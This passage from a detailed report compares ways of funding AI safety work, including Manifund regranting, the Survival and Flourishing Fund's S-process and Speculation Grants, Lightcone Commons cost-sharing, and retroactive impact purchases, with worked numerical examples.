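| Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers | 4 | $115,000 | 6% |
| A feature film about humans gradually losing control to AI | 2 | $100,000 | 5% |
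| AI Digest, interactive explanations of AI | 4 | $97,000 | 5% |
| Research on "acausal" interactions between AI systems | 3 | $80,000 | 4% |
| Asterisk magazine's fellowship for AI bloggers | 2 | $70,000 | 4% |

These eight took 56% of the money. The other 80 projects shared about $870,000, or just under $11,000 each.

Manifund does not record whether a recipient is a person or an organization, so this breakdown relies on project titles and short descriptions. About $135,000, or 7% of the money, went to projects whose titles plainly describe one person's salary, training, research or travel. Including every small research or software project that one or two people could have run raises the total to about $415,000, or 21%. Established organizations, including Forethought, Lightcone, Apart and the team behind AI Digest, received about $895,000, or 45%. Most of the rest went to young organizations,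 films and other media, and teams that are hard to classify.

The established organizations' share of the money rose late in the cycle, from 30% between April and November 2025 to 59% from December onward. Forethought got all of its $365,000 in February 2026, and Lightcone got $125,000 of its $135,000 in December and January. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what he had left, although he explained that he had meant his budget for individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their developers.

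Manifund considers such grants less suitable when an organization has already raised more than $1 million, because larger funders should know about it. Two regrantors who made them anyway wrote that Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual funders, and another thought Forethought was short of money. Some organizations also raise money at the end of the year, which may partly explain the timing. But finding Lightcone didn't require private knowledge, and a regrantor with money left over at the end of a cycle may simply choose a safe, familiar organization.

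### The first $100,000

Manifund argues that a part-time grantmaker's first $100,000 will often do more good than a professional's last $100,000. A professional with $10 million who funds the best projects she knows about first will spend her last $100,000 on projects that barely reach the funding bar. A researcher with $100,000 may know only five people who need money, but just one or two of them have to be better choices than the professional's weakest grants. The argument holds if the professional would have missed those people and the researcher can tell which of the five are good.

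The Future Fund's experience supports the first condition. Its staff believed they would not otherwise have heard of most of the projects that regrantors funded. They also said they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion any special weight. If they were right, regrantors were useful mainly for finding projects, and their judgment made a difference to only about a fifth of the money.

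Joel Becker's large professional network was less useful to him in 2023, though he had expected it to be his main advantage as a regrantor. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* describes eight grants worth $51,000. Only one came from asking his contacts for recommendations, and one more came from something he already knew. He suspects that he had too few conversations in person that year, and that people don't think of new organizations when the budget is only $50,000.

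By Becker's account, three of his eight recipients applied for funding only because of him. One was Robert Long, an expert on AI consciousness, who used $7,200 from Becker to spend five weeks on research instead of looking for a job. An open-application fund has to wait for people to apply, so it cannot find recipients this way. Nanda's $200,000 grant to Forethought also began when he asked the organization to apply.

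Speed is a weaker argument for regranting than it used to be. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, points out that Manifund's regrantors were the first funders of the research group Timaeus, though not the largest, and argues that months matter when AI is advancing so quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund was slow in 2023, but BlueDot now answers small requests within days, so regranting has little speed advantage for small grants. It can still be faster for someone who needs $50,000 or $100,000.

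Manifund also considers regranting easier to expand than a foundation, because adding a regrantor takes less work than hiring and managing a grantmaker. But Becker expected each regrantor's grants to get worse more quickly than a central fund's as spending grows, because one person sees fewer opportunities and uses up the best ones first. If he is right, extra money should go to additional regrantors rather than into larger budgets for existing ones.

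Under its plans for 2026, with $5 million, Manifund would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. The larger budgets would make up $3 million of the $4 million in starting budgets. The late grants to established organizations suggest that some regrantors were running out of new ideas at about $100,000, so the 20 smaller budgets look like the better use of the money.

### Who gets a budget, and whom they know

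A regrantor's personal knowledge helps only with people in their network. When Manifund launched its program, one commenter objected that regrantors from similar backgrounds would find similar projects, and that none appeared to be from Africa or Latin America. A regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had basically no effect on what he funded. Manifund agreed that the group was heavily concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and invited people elsewhere to apply for budgets. In the first week, it received 15 applications, accepted two and shortlisted four more.

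Manifund now counts geography and subject matter among its criteria. Strangers can also post proposals, although Becker guessed in 2023 that regrantors found most of the projects they funded elsewhere. Manifund published a list of 34 people it would like as regrantors in 2026. Fifteen were past or present regrantors, and several others were successful grantees or employees of AI companies. Only one was under the heading for people with interesting networks, and Manifund said it wanted more. Three of its regrantors were also the reviewers for the grantmaking.ai round, so a stranger who failed to impress them may have lost two chances at funding.

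The same relationships create conflicts of interest, because a mentor may be too generous to a student even when right about the student's ability. But Manifund wants mentors to fund their own students, because a mentor knows things about them that a large fund does not. It said it would have preferred Evan Hubinger, a regrantor who works at Anthropic, to support the people he mentored at MATS instead of giving money to MATS itself.

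The sharpest dispute was over two of the original $50,000 budgets, which went to Manifund's own staff. One went to co-founder Austin Chen and the other to Rachel Weinberg, who built the website and had recently married him. An anonymous commenter called the arrangement close to corrupt and pointed to Weinberg's lack of experience. Chen answered that they needed to use the product to improve it, that he had consulted the charity's advisors before hiring her, and that they had told the main donor about the budgets in advance. Weinberg said she had been uncomfortable with the idea and initially refused, but that making grants had already helped her fix many small problems with the site. Another commenter thought $10,000 would have been enough for testing, but Chen replied that this would pay for about one grant.

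Disclosure was the main safeguard in this case. The commenter could see who held the budget, and anyone could read Weinberg's grants and her reasons for them. Regrantors in the latest cycle also disclosed connections in some of their explanations. Disclosure does not stop a grant by itself, so it helps only if readers object and donors respond.

Paying regrantors creates another conflict. The Future Fund based regrantors' pay partly on how many grants they made, which could encourage them to fund weak projects. Chen suspected this had created bad incentives. Manifund's first regrantors were all volunteers.

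### Little time, and other funders' rejections

Manifund would like its volunteer regrantors to spend at least five hours a month talking to potential grantees and writing up grants. If 13 people did that for the fifteen months of the latest cycle, they worked 975 hours, or 6.7 hours for each of the 146 grants. The earlier estimate for the Long-Term Future Fund is 5 to 18 hours per grant, including time spent on rejected applications. Manifund's grants may therefore have received similar or somewhat less attention, though nobody has published the hours its regrantors actually worked.

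Three of the ten regrantors announced for 2025 do not appear in the list of grants. In November 2026 Becker still had about $99,000 in his budget, according to Manifund's *Joel Becker*. Waiting is better than making a bad grant, but unspent money doesn't help applicants in the meantime. Manifund responds that busy people often come across good projects in their normal work, and that paying experts to evaluate grants full-time would take them away from research. Becker found regranting time-consuming but enjoyed it more than he had expected. He said the prospect of looking foolish in front of colleagues made him think harder about his grants than about his private donations.

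Regrantors are also likely to see projects that other funders have rejected. If the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving both turned down an applicant, a regrantor who then funds them may know something the other funders didn't, or may just have lower standards. Open Philanthropy had more or less turned down two of the eight projects that Becker funded.

According to Manifund, a large funder may reject a good project because it lacks information, fears for its reputation or misjudges the project's value. A regrantor should give more weight to a rejection by several experts who read the proposal carefully than to one over reputation, which is little evidence of the work's quality. But regrantors often can't tell which kind of rejection occurred unless the applicant or funder explains it. When Nanda gave Asterisk's blogging fellowship $60,000, he wrote that existing funders had overlooked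 it and had not rejected it. Becker left some projects that excited him to other funders with more relevant expertise, who funded them.

### When the most optimistic person decides

Philosophers call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, the action happens if the most optimistic of them favors it, even if all the others oppose it. The curse matters most when a mistake does harm, for example when a project publishes a dangerous method or damages relations with a government.

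Suppose a project has a true value of −1 on some scale, so it would be better if nobody funded it. Each regrantor estimates its value with a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and funds it if the estimate is above zero. A single regrantor makes this mistake with a probability of about 16%. If *p* is that probability and *n* regrantors judge independently, the chance that at least one of them funds the project is

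1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 14 regrantors, the size of Manifund's first group, the chance is about 91%. If three of them averaged their estimates and made one joint decision, it would be 4%.

By the same arithmetic, a good project is more likely to be funded under regranting. If its true value is +1, a single regrantor wrongly rejects it 16% of the time and the panel of three 4% of the time, but 14 independent regrantors will almost never all reject it. Regranting therefore suits projects that might be very valuable and would waste little more than the grant if they failed, while a committee is safer for projects that could hurt other people.

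The 91% figure is a worst case because it applies only if all 14 regrantors see the project, and most projects probably reach only a few. Regrantors can also read one another's comments, so an optimistic one may learn why a colleague declined. But they may anchor on the first public endorsement, as reviewers in the grantmaking.ai round could.

The Future Fund dealt with the problem by having its staff screen every grant for possible harm. If the reviewer is no better than the regrantors but makes independent mistakes, this second check reduces the 91% to about 15%. The staff said they had seen few proposals that looked harmful, and that their caution may have blocked some good ones. Manifund's check for legality and mission gives less protection against a well-intentioned project that turns out badly.

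One commenter with experience at the Long-Term Future Fund preferred its practice of averaging managers' votes. Chen thought voting made sense for grants above perhaps $100,000, but that speed mattered more for grants under about $20,000. The program still lets regrantors decide alone on larger sums. Four grants in the latest cycle were for about $100,000 or more. Becker provided the entire $150,000 that Lyptus received, although he wrote that colleagues had strongly influenced him.

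### Regrantors with their own money

Manifund has begun to let donors act as regrantors. People with at least $50,000 to give in 2026 can use its platform to make their own grants, while Manifund handles the agreements and payments. They can also invest in companies or lend to them, and any proceeds normally return to their Manifund balance. Jueyan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has used the platform to lend $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch.

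Manifund is particularly interested in AI company employees, who know the field well and may soon be able to sell valuable shares. It wants some of them to pay for part of their own regranting budgets in 2026. Regrantors have good reason to be careful with their own money, but no outside donor decides whether their judgment deserves another budget, and their budgets depend partly on their wealth. Larger gifts from employees may also make conflicts of interest more serious. Hubinger and Tristan Hume, another Anthropic employee, were among the regrantors who gave Apollo Research $335,000 in 2023. Apollo has since tested Anthropic's models, though nothing suggests that the grants influenced those tests.

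Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, ran the pilot. According to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, he asked for help with the logistics of small grants and opened his program the same day. He mainly funds alignment research and looks for ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support. Each grant is $10,000, so most failures would cost little. He had made ten grants by early July 2026. He says he judges people by their best ideas, which fits the argument for having many people make funding decisions independently.

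The Falcon Fund gives one regrantor much more money and a narrower subject. Its initial target was $2 million, forty times the smallest budgets of 2023. *Manifund's Falcon Fund* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2026) announced in April that the fund would support animal welfare, with a particular interest in how advanced AI will affect animals. Marcus Abramovitch alone decides on grants, which range from $25,000 to $150,000, and he promises an answer within a week. He takes no salary, and Manifund keeps 5% for its costs.

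Because one person is in charge, the case for the fund depends heavily on his record. The announcement credited Abramovitch with encouraging a friend to start Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work. A commenter, Michael Dickens, objected that Mechanize's founders deny that misaligned AI is a serious risk, so this should not count as an achievement in AI safety. Abramovitch answered that his friend was already starting the company and that he would have left the story out. Chen, who had wanted it included, took responsibility for any errors and said he thought the company was good or at least neutral for the world.

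## How the S-process divides money among projects

The S-process combines the views of several evaluators into a single list of grants without requiring them to agree, as a fund's managers must, or leaving the decision to one person, as regranting does. The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the S-process with Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). According to SFF, the "S" stands for simulation, because evaluators and funders work in an app that simulates the grantmaking before anyone commits money.

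Evaluators draw a curve for each project instead of proposing a grant size. The curve shows how much good another dollar would do, given how much the project already has. It slopes down and eventually reaches zero. For example, the first $50,000 might let a researcher keep working, and the next $50,000 might pay for an assistant she could manage without. SFF calls these curves marginal utility functions in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much they value giving each one another dollar to allocate. Both groups revise their curves over a series of meetings.

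The algorithm then hands out the money in small steps. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been an evaluator in four SFF rounds, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that everyone takes turns giving to whichever project they currently value most.

### Two evaluators and $100,000

Suppose a funder has $100,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $50,000. The programmer from the earlier examples needs $40,000 for the tool. A survey of AI researchers also needs $40,000, and a training course could use the whole $100,000. Ana loves the tool, Ben loves the survey, and both mildly like the course.

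| Project | Ana's value per dollar | Ben's value per dollar | Grant under the S-process | Grant if the funder averaged the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10, falling by 1 with each $10,000; 0 after $40,000 | 0 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Survey | 0 | 10, falling by 1 with each $10,000; 0 after $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Course | 6, falling by 0.1 with each $10,000 | Same as Ana | $20,000 | $100,000 |

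The evaluators take turns placing $10,000. Ana puts her first $10,000 into the tool and Ben puts his into the survey. On Ana's second turn, the tool has dropped to 9, but the course is still at 6, so she chooses the tool again. After four turns each, the tool and the survey have all the money they need, so Ana and Ben both put their last $10,000 into the course.

If the funder averaged the two evaluators' scores instead, the tool would start at (10 + 0) / 2 = 5. The course would start at 6, and even its last $10,000 would score 5.1, so the course would get all the money.

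The Survival and Flourishing Fund prefers the first result. It designed the process to favor projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that all of them are excited about, according to a summary of its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. This suits research that only a few people can judge. Evaluators also gain nothing by exaggerating. If Ana multiplied all her scores by ten, the averaging method would give the tool its full $40,000 instead of nothing. In the S-process her grants would stay the same, because her scores only determine the order in which she spends her own share.

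The funder's trust matters more. With $70,000, Ana would pay for the whole tool and put $30,000 into the course, while Ben would have only $30,000 for the survey.

One enthusiast is enough to get a project funded, a weakness the S-process shares with regranting. Ben may have scored the tool at zero because he thinks it is useless or because he thinks it is dangerous, and the algorithm treats both opinions the same way. Only the funder, who has the final say over every grant, can block the tool's grant.

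After the money runs out, the algorithm can also use the curves to allocate an imaginary budget. SFF did this and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

### Speculation Grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2026) says that a round takes six to eight months and that the main round now happens once a year. That is too slow for an organization with three months of runway, so SFF gives about 40 people, called Speculators, budgets for Speculation Grants, which each can approve alone. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) puts the typical budget at $400,000 and the average at around $500,000, for a total of about $20 million. A Speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request, but there is no deadline for a decision. Most organizations get the money within a month of approval.

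A Speculation Grant also guarantees that evaluators will consider the project in the next round. An evaluator can add an application without one, but more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a grant. Speculators therefore make the first decision for most applicants, and approval from one of the 40 is enough to advance.

SFF does not fund individuals directly, so our programmer would first have to find a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the money on a project's behalf. To enter the 2026 main round, the programmer had to apply by April 22 and have a grant approved by a Speculator by May 6. That grant would probably have arrived by early June. SFF published the main round's recommendations on September 30, more than five months after the application deadline, and expected to pay them by the end of the year. Someone who applied on April 23 could still get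 a Speculation Grant but would have to wait for the next main round.

SFF subtracts the early money from whatever the round recommends. If the Speculation Grant is *Y* and the evaluators recommend *Z* in total, the applicant later receives an additional

max(0, *Z* − *Y*).

If a programmer receives $20,000 from a Speculator and the evaluators later recommend $40,000, the programmer gets another $20,000. If they recommend only $10,000, the programmer keeps the first $20,000 but gets nothing more. Taking the early grant therefore never reduces the total, though SFF warns that a poor evaluation afterwards can hurt both the applicant's reputation and the Speculator's.

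The evaluation also changes how much the Speculator can give away next. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) values each grant on a scale where the best dollar Tallinn grants in the round counts as $1. In SFF's example, a Speculator named Alice has a budget of $200,000 and grants $50,000 to an institute. Based on the evaluators' curves, that grant is worth $33,000. Tallinn chooses the total to add back to all the Speculators' budgets, which in this example is three times the combined value of their grants. Alice's budget therefore gains 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and she ends with $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. If she is also an evaluator in that round, SFF removes her opinions before calculating the result.

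This rewards Speculators for predicting what a panel will like a few months later, usually long before anyone knows whether the project worked. A Speculator who funds a promising project that the panel overlooks will lose budget, even if the project later succeeds. SFF still lets Speculators make such grants, and a large budget makes that easier.

### The 2026 main round

Twelve evaluators took part in the 2026 main round, six in the Main Track and three in each of two smaller tracks. The Freedom Track covers ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and the Fairness Track covers ways AI could help disadvantaged people. SFF expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million, but Manifund reports that SFF had recommended $63.13 million by October 15, in 115 grants to 114 organizations. The recommended grants averaged about $549,000, far more than most independent researchers would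 ask for.

| Source of the recommendation | SFF's estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10M to $20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track | $2M to $4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track | $2M to $4M | $8.02M |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | None | $10.40M |

Part of the increase came from Dustin Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a second funder and is providing $29.03 million of the total. But Tallinn's $34.10 million alone exceeded the top of the estimate. SFF's forecasts tend to be low. All five rounds listed in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* from late 2022 through 2024 paid out more than SFF had estimated.

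The Freedom Track received almost eight times the upper estimate. Because the S-process allocates money according to how much the funders trust each evaluator, Tallinn and Moskovitz probably found that track's choices the most convincing. The Synthetic Mean Recommender appears from its name to be an artificial evaluator whose curves average those of the real ones. If so, the S-process distributed about a sixth of the money by averaging, a method it otherwise avoids.

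The evaluators had very little time for decisions of this size. They had about 200 proposals, compared with about 120 in 2025, and SFF asked each evaluator for 30 hours. At 30 hours each, the twelve evaluators could spend a combined 1.8 hours on each proposal, close to the lower estimate for the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grants averaged about $43,000. They would be recommending roughly $175,000 in grants for each hour worked. Some evaluators worked much longer. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the expected 30 hours on a round, but he still felt short of time in 2026 and thought nobody could keep that many applications in their head.

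Another evaluator published a harsher account, *SFF is very suboptimal*, in the summer of 2026, before the funders had decided. The critic doubted having read any application in full, because the applications were so long, and reported that colleagues often relied on AI summaries. Some evaluators also seemed to misunderstand their own curves. One had drawn every curve to reach zero at $1.7 million, and changed several after the critic objected. A commenter who may have been that person agreed with the criticism overall but said the $1.7 million made more sense in context.

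The critic also thought the evaluators paid too little attention to runway and to whether another funder would cover a project anyway. These are serious omissions because the S-process relies on estimates of the value of the next dollar, and an evaluator cannot draw the curve properly without knowing how much money the project will have.

A member of SFF's team replied that evaluators only had to skim the full list and form opinions on 50 proposals, and that they could divide the work in the app. They added that Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so not every applicant was waiting for September. They thought a shorter form would attract more careless applications.

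Neither evaluator thought the grants themselves were bad. The critic guessed that SFF achieved over half of what a better system could with the same money, and Mowshowitz's overall view was positive. Both had hopes for a competing platform that Habryka was building, and Mowshowitz had agreed to join it as an evaluator.

### A recommendation is not yet money

On September 9, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, admitted to more serious problems. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote that the round had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He added that SFC had not facilitated some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. An applicant could therefore persuade a Speculator and then an evaluator and still get nothing from the round.

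The dispute was at least partly about which projects were eligible. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes confusing new policies meant to keep advocacy projects from taking a large share of the grants. SFC says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Evaluators had already spent time on applications that these rules later affected.

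SFC also asked a panel of nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It has named four members: the Center for AI Safety, the research center CHAI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Each member could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. SFC says that the opinions are not binding, and that its earlier messages wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. The panel gives people a way to object to a project they think is harmful, which the curves do not. But some members work in the same field as the applicants and may compete with them for money.

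Another grant fell through after it was announced. On September 30, SFF published a recommendation to fund John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher. It withdrew the recommendation on October 3, saying it had since learned of public statements by Wentworth that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended money. Manifund reports the decision but does not quote the statements. Wentworth does not appear to have responded publicly.

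The round's total fell by about $1.4 million in the first half of October, though it is unclear how much of the drop came from Wentworth's grant. SFF still warns that details of some recommendations may change.

A recommendation makes payment likely but does not guarantee it, so someone living on grants cannot safely count it as income. A researcher who gave up a job on September 30 could have lost the expected salary three days later. A Speculation Grant that has already been paid is a much safer basis for leaving a job, even if it covers only a few months.

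### Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

Habryka's team first used the S-process outside SFF's own rounds in 2023, for Lightspeed Grants. The team launched the program that June and took applications for a month, according to LessWrong's page on *Lightcone Infrastructure*. Lightspeed accounted for $9.62 million of the $21.29 million that SFF announced for the second half of 2023, a total that includes Lightspeed at Tallinn's request.

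In July 2026 Habryka started a larger version, Lightcone Commons, which is open to any number of funders. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen quotes him calling philanthropy "one of the most cursed games". Applicants have an incentive to oversell themselves, and Habryka (2026) argues in *Lightcone Commons* that foundations rarely attract excellent evaluators. He wants donors to be able to share good evaluators without each building a foundation.

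The application has only four required questions. Individuals can apply without a charity's backing, and nobody needs a Speculation Grant to enter on equal terms. Evaluators can ignore subjects they know little about. This should reduce the workload that was a problem for SFF, but it may also leave some applications without a close reading by any evaluator.

Funders can follow one or more evaluators or choose projects themselves. If several want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to the amounts they are giving away in the round. For example, if one funder is giving away $10 million and another $5 million, and both want to fund a $150,000 project, the first pays $100,000 and the second pays $50,000. If the first funder is willing to support the project only until its total funding reaches $90,000, they split that amount into $60,000 and $30,000, and the second funder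 pays the remaining $60,000 alone.

Funders pay standard fees of 5% on top of the grant, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they followed. If the two funders were equally interested in the $150,000 project, they would pay $105,000 and $52,500, including fees. Habryka lowers the fees for large donors. On $45 million of grants, a full 2% fee would be $900,000, an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 evaluators listed in November. This is fair pay for demanding work, but it gives evaluators a reason to promote their own judgment and to favor spending money over holding it back.

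The platform waived its fees on money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which Habryka had helped manage. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* welcomed the waiver but thought the greater risk was that evaluators would favor friends and former colleagues.

A funder can give a budget to a direct grantor, who makes grants immediately and alone to projects that cannot wait. Suppose a direct grantor gives our programmer $10,000 in September and the next round allocates $40,000 to the tool. The first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget, and the programmer receives the other $30,000. If the round allocates nothing, the programmer keeps the $10,000 and the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller. Like SFF's Speculators, the grantor takes the risk that evaluators will disagree. By default, a successful grant only restores the budget, but Habryka encourages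 funders to increase the budget for especially good choices and to repay part of a grant that nearly qualified.

Habryka has also tried to make recommendations more dependable. When a round ends, each funder locks in an amount and promises to pay it within two months. A funder who breaks this promise can never take part again, and Habryka says he will try to replace the missing money. No funder or evaluator can veto another's grant, but Habryka can refuse to send a grant through Lightcone's nonprofit or company. The funder would then have to pay the recipient some other way.

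The first round closed to applicants on August 23, with recommendations due around October 23. By November 1 Lightcone Commons had not published a list of grants or a final total, but it said it expected funders to grant about $45 million, up from the $15 million to $25 million in the launch announcement. Manifund found one result elsewhere, an announcement by the prediction market company Manifold Markets that funders on the platform had decided to grant it $275,000. The round seems to have ended roughly on time, and it was at least twice as fast as SFF's. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell how much went to independent researchers or how often a single evaluator's enthusiasm decided a grant.

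### Funder chicken

Cost-sharing is partly a response to "funder chicken", in which several funders want a project to go ahead but each waits for another to pay. The project may run out of money before any of them pays.

Suppose the two funders from the previous example each think the $150,000 project would do as much good as $200,000 spent elsewhere. The table shows what each funder gains after subtracting its own payment.

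| Who pays | Gain to the $10M funder | Gain to the $5M funder |
|---|---|---|
| The $10M funder alone | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| The $5M funder alone | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Both, in proportion to budget | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

Each funder would rather pay alone than see the project fail, but would most like the other to pay, so without an agreement they may both wait. Sharing the cost reduces what each contributes, and the platform sets a deadline for everyone's decision. Funders can also see how the costs would be divided. If one changes its budget, the others can change theirs, and the round ends only when all approve.

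Funders still have a reason to hide their interest in a project. If the smaller funder pretends not to care about the project and the larger one still pays, the smaller funder saves $50,000 for something else. Mowshowitz says that people can game the system to some extent but that everyone would notice. This is plausible among a few funders who know one another and meet every few months, but it seems less likely to hold if hundreds of newly rich donors join, as Habryka hopes some will.

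A funder can also lower its share of a project's funding by bringing less money to the platform. If the larger funder gives $5 million through Lightcone Commons and its other $5 million privately, the two funders' budgets in the round are equal. The larger funder's share of the $150,000 project falls from $100,000 to $75,000, even though it gives away as much as before.

Cost-sharing also doesn't account for funders outside the platform. Many of Coefficient Giving's main AI safety grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any one source, such as Good Ventures. For those groups, a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about one more dollar, so a donor who waits may cost the group about two dollars. In other cases, Good Ventures is willing to cover the entire budget, and a donor who gives first mostly saves Good Ventures money. A small donor may not know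 which situation applies.

SFF uses matching pledges to encourage other donors. Under a two-to-one pledge, an outside gift of $10,000 brings the project $20,000 from SFF's funder, up to a limit. If nobody else gives, the project gets none of the matching money. Tallinn applied similar pressure to the other funders in Lightcone's first round by offering $10 million only if they provided at least $10 million between them. If they had all waited for him to pay, he would not have contributed either.

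## Paying for work after it is done

Most of the funders described so far decide whether to fund a project before anyone knows how it will turn out. Retroactive funding pays for finished work, based on how valuable it seems to have been. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the usual argument for this approach: "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* quotes him and considers whether experience has supported his claim.

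### The case for waiting

Ben Kuhn, who sold half the impact of a blog post in 2015, compares retroactive funding to buying a shirt. Shoppers choose among finished shirts, whereas a grantmaker pays the tailor first and hopes for a good one. When buyers pay only for finished shirts, a tailor who runs out of cloth bears the loss, and so has more reason to finish. Kuhn thinks an even bigger advantage is that funders can see the finished work before paying, because philanthropic projects are much harder to predict than shirts.

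Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher who manages the Corrigibility Research Fund, had to make such predictions in the summer of 2026. He read more than 100 grant applications and initially judged about three quarters of them unpromising. *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* explains that he expected most applicants to write persuasively instead of neutrally, and some to lie. He held obviously AI-written applications against the applicant, although he regretted that this could hurt brilliant outsiders. Like the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, he often learned more from an applicant's track record than from the proposal, but finished research is better evidence than either.

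Retroactive payment can also save researchers the work of applying. According to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), academic researchers spend about 15% of their time raising money, or nearly eight weeks a year.

*A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) models a funder who can reduce the cost of research in advance or reward results afterwards. In the model, a funder who considers only the current period must either use prizes or settle for less novel research than is ideal.

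### Who pays the rent

Suppose no fund will give our programmer the $40,000 needed to build the tool, but a prize fund promises $100,000 in a year if the tool proves useful. The programmer thinks there is a 40% chance of this, so the expected payment is 0.4 × $100,000 = $40,000, which covers the cost. But without savings, the programmer cannot pay for rent and computing in the meantime, so the tool never gets built. A loan would not solve the problem, because there is a 60% chance that there would be no prize money to repay it.

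Even a programmer with savings may sensibly refuse. Someone who starts with $60,000 ends up with $20,000 if the tool fails and $120,000 if it succeeds. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. Under that assumption, the gamble is worth as much as having

$20,000^0.6 × $120,000^0.4 ≈ $41,000

for certain. Accepting it is therefore like giving up $19,000. The prize would have to be about $292,000 before this programmer was willing to try.

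This can make prizes expensive for the funder. Ten grants of $40,000 cost $400,000 and produce about four useful tools. Four prizes of $100,000 cost the same, but four of $292,000 cost nearly $1.2 million.

The comparison understates the value of prizes in two ways. First, it assumes that the programmer knows no more than the funder about the chance of success. Someone who privately thinks the chance is 10% may take a grant but probably won't risk working for a prize, so prizes can discourage weak projects. Second, some researchers would do the work for its own sake and need much less encouragement. Retroactive funding is best suited to people who already have a salary or savings, and to work that takes days instead of months.

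A contest spreads the risk of going unpaid over many people. In 2023 AI Alignment Awards offered prizes for new ideas on two problems, one of them corrigibility. It received 118 submissions and awarded seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five of $1,000, so 106 entries won nothing. An unsuccessful entrant loses all the time spent on the research, whereas an unsuccessful grant application may take only an afternoon. Harms argues that prizes sometimes buy more research per dollar than grants. Part of the reason is that unsuccessful entrants do their research without pay.

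Someone else, such as an investor, can carry the risk by paying the programmer now in return for a share of any prize. Otherwise the money has to come from a grant. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which considers how AI systems that do science could fund their work, also concludes that retroactive payment should supplement grants, because experiments need money immediately.

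### The Impact Purchase of 2015

Two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, tried retroactive funding on a small scale in 2015. They planned to spend $10,000, in ten rounds of $1,000, on completed projects with a lasting humanitarian benefit. In return they received "certificates of impact", which recorded that they owned part of the credit for each project they bought into, at most about half.

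Sellers had to name the smallest sum they would accept to undo the good their project had done. This separated the value of the work from the hours it took. Christiano and Grace estimated each project's impact themselves and combined these estimates with the asking prices in an auction that encouraged honesty. According to Kuhn, his asking price affected only whether they bought his post, not how much they paid.

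In a simplified auction, suppose the buyers value one post at 600 points and another at 300, and can buy only one. The first author asks for $200 and the second for $250, so the first offers 3 points per dollar and the second 1.2. The first author wins and receives $500, the highest price at which the winning post still offers 1.2 points per dollar. Asking for $400 would have brought the same $500, and asking for $550 would have lost the sale, so the author gains nothing by exaggerating.

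The Impact Purchase's first round received eight submissions, according to its *Impact purchase first round results* (2015). The organizers set three aside as too hard to evaluate: teaching at a summer program, arranging translations and mentoring. They bought shares in two of the others.

| Project | How the organizers estimated its value | Value | Share bought | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn's post on whether donation matching works | Full understanding would raise $6,000 more a year; the post supplied 1/30 of it, for three years | $600 | 50% | $600 |
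| Oliver Habryka's organization of parties for readers of an online novel | 1,300 guests at $15 each, with a quarter of the credit to Habryka | About $5,000 | 3% | $400 |

By these estimates, they paid $1,000 for about $450 worth of impact. This does not show that they overpaid, because they warned that the dollar values were useful only for comparing projects with one another. But Kuhn also reports that, by their own evaluations, the price was almost double what the same impact would have cost through the top charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He attributed the high price to the small number of sellers and expected prices to fall as more joined.

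Estimating the value of finished work still takes a lot of guesswork. Everyone could read Kuhn's post, but its value depended on how many donors would change their plans because of it. If the post had supplied a tenth of a full understanding instead of a thirtieth, its estimated value would have been $1,800.

The organizers found it hard to evaluate projects accurately without spending more time than a $1,000 round justified. They expected this to get easier with practice, since they could compare new projects with old ones and reuse estimates such as the value of attracting one new person to effective altruism. Dividing credit was also hard. Habryka's central organizing had perhaps doubled the size of the parties, but local hosts had done much of the work.

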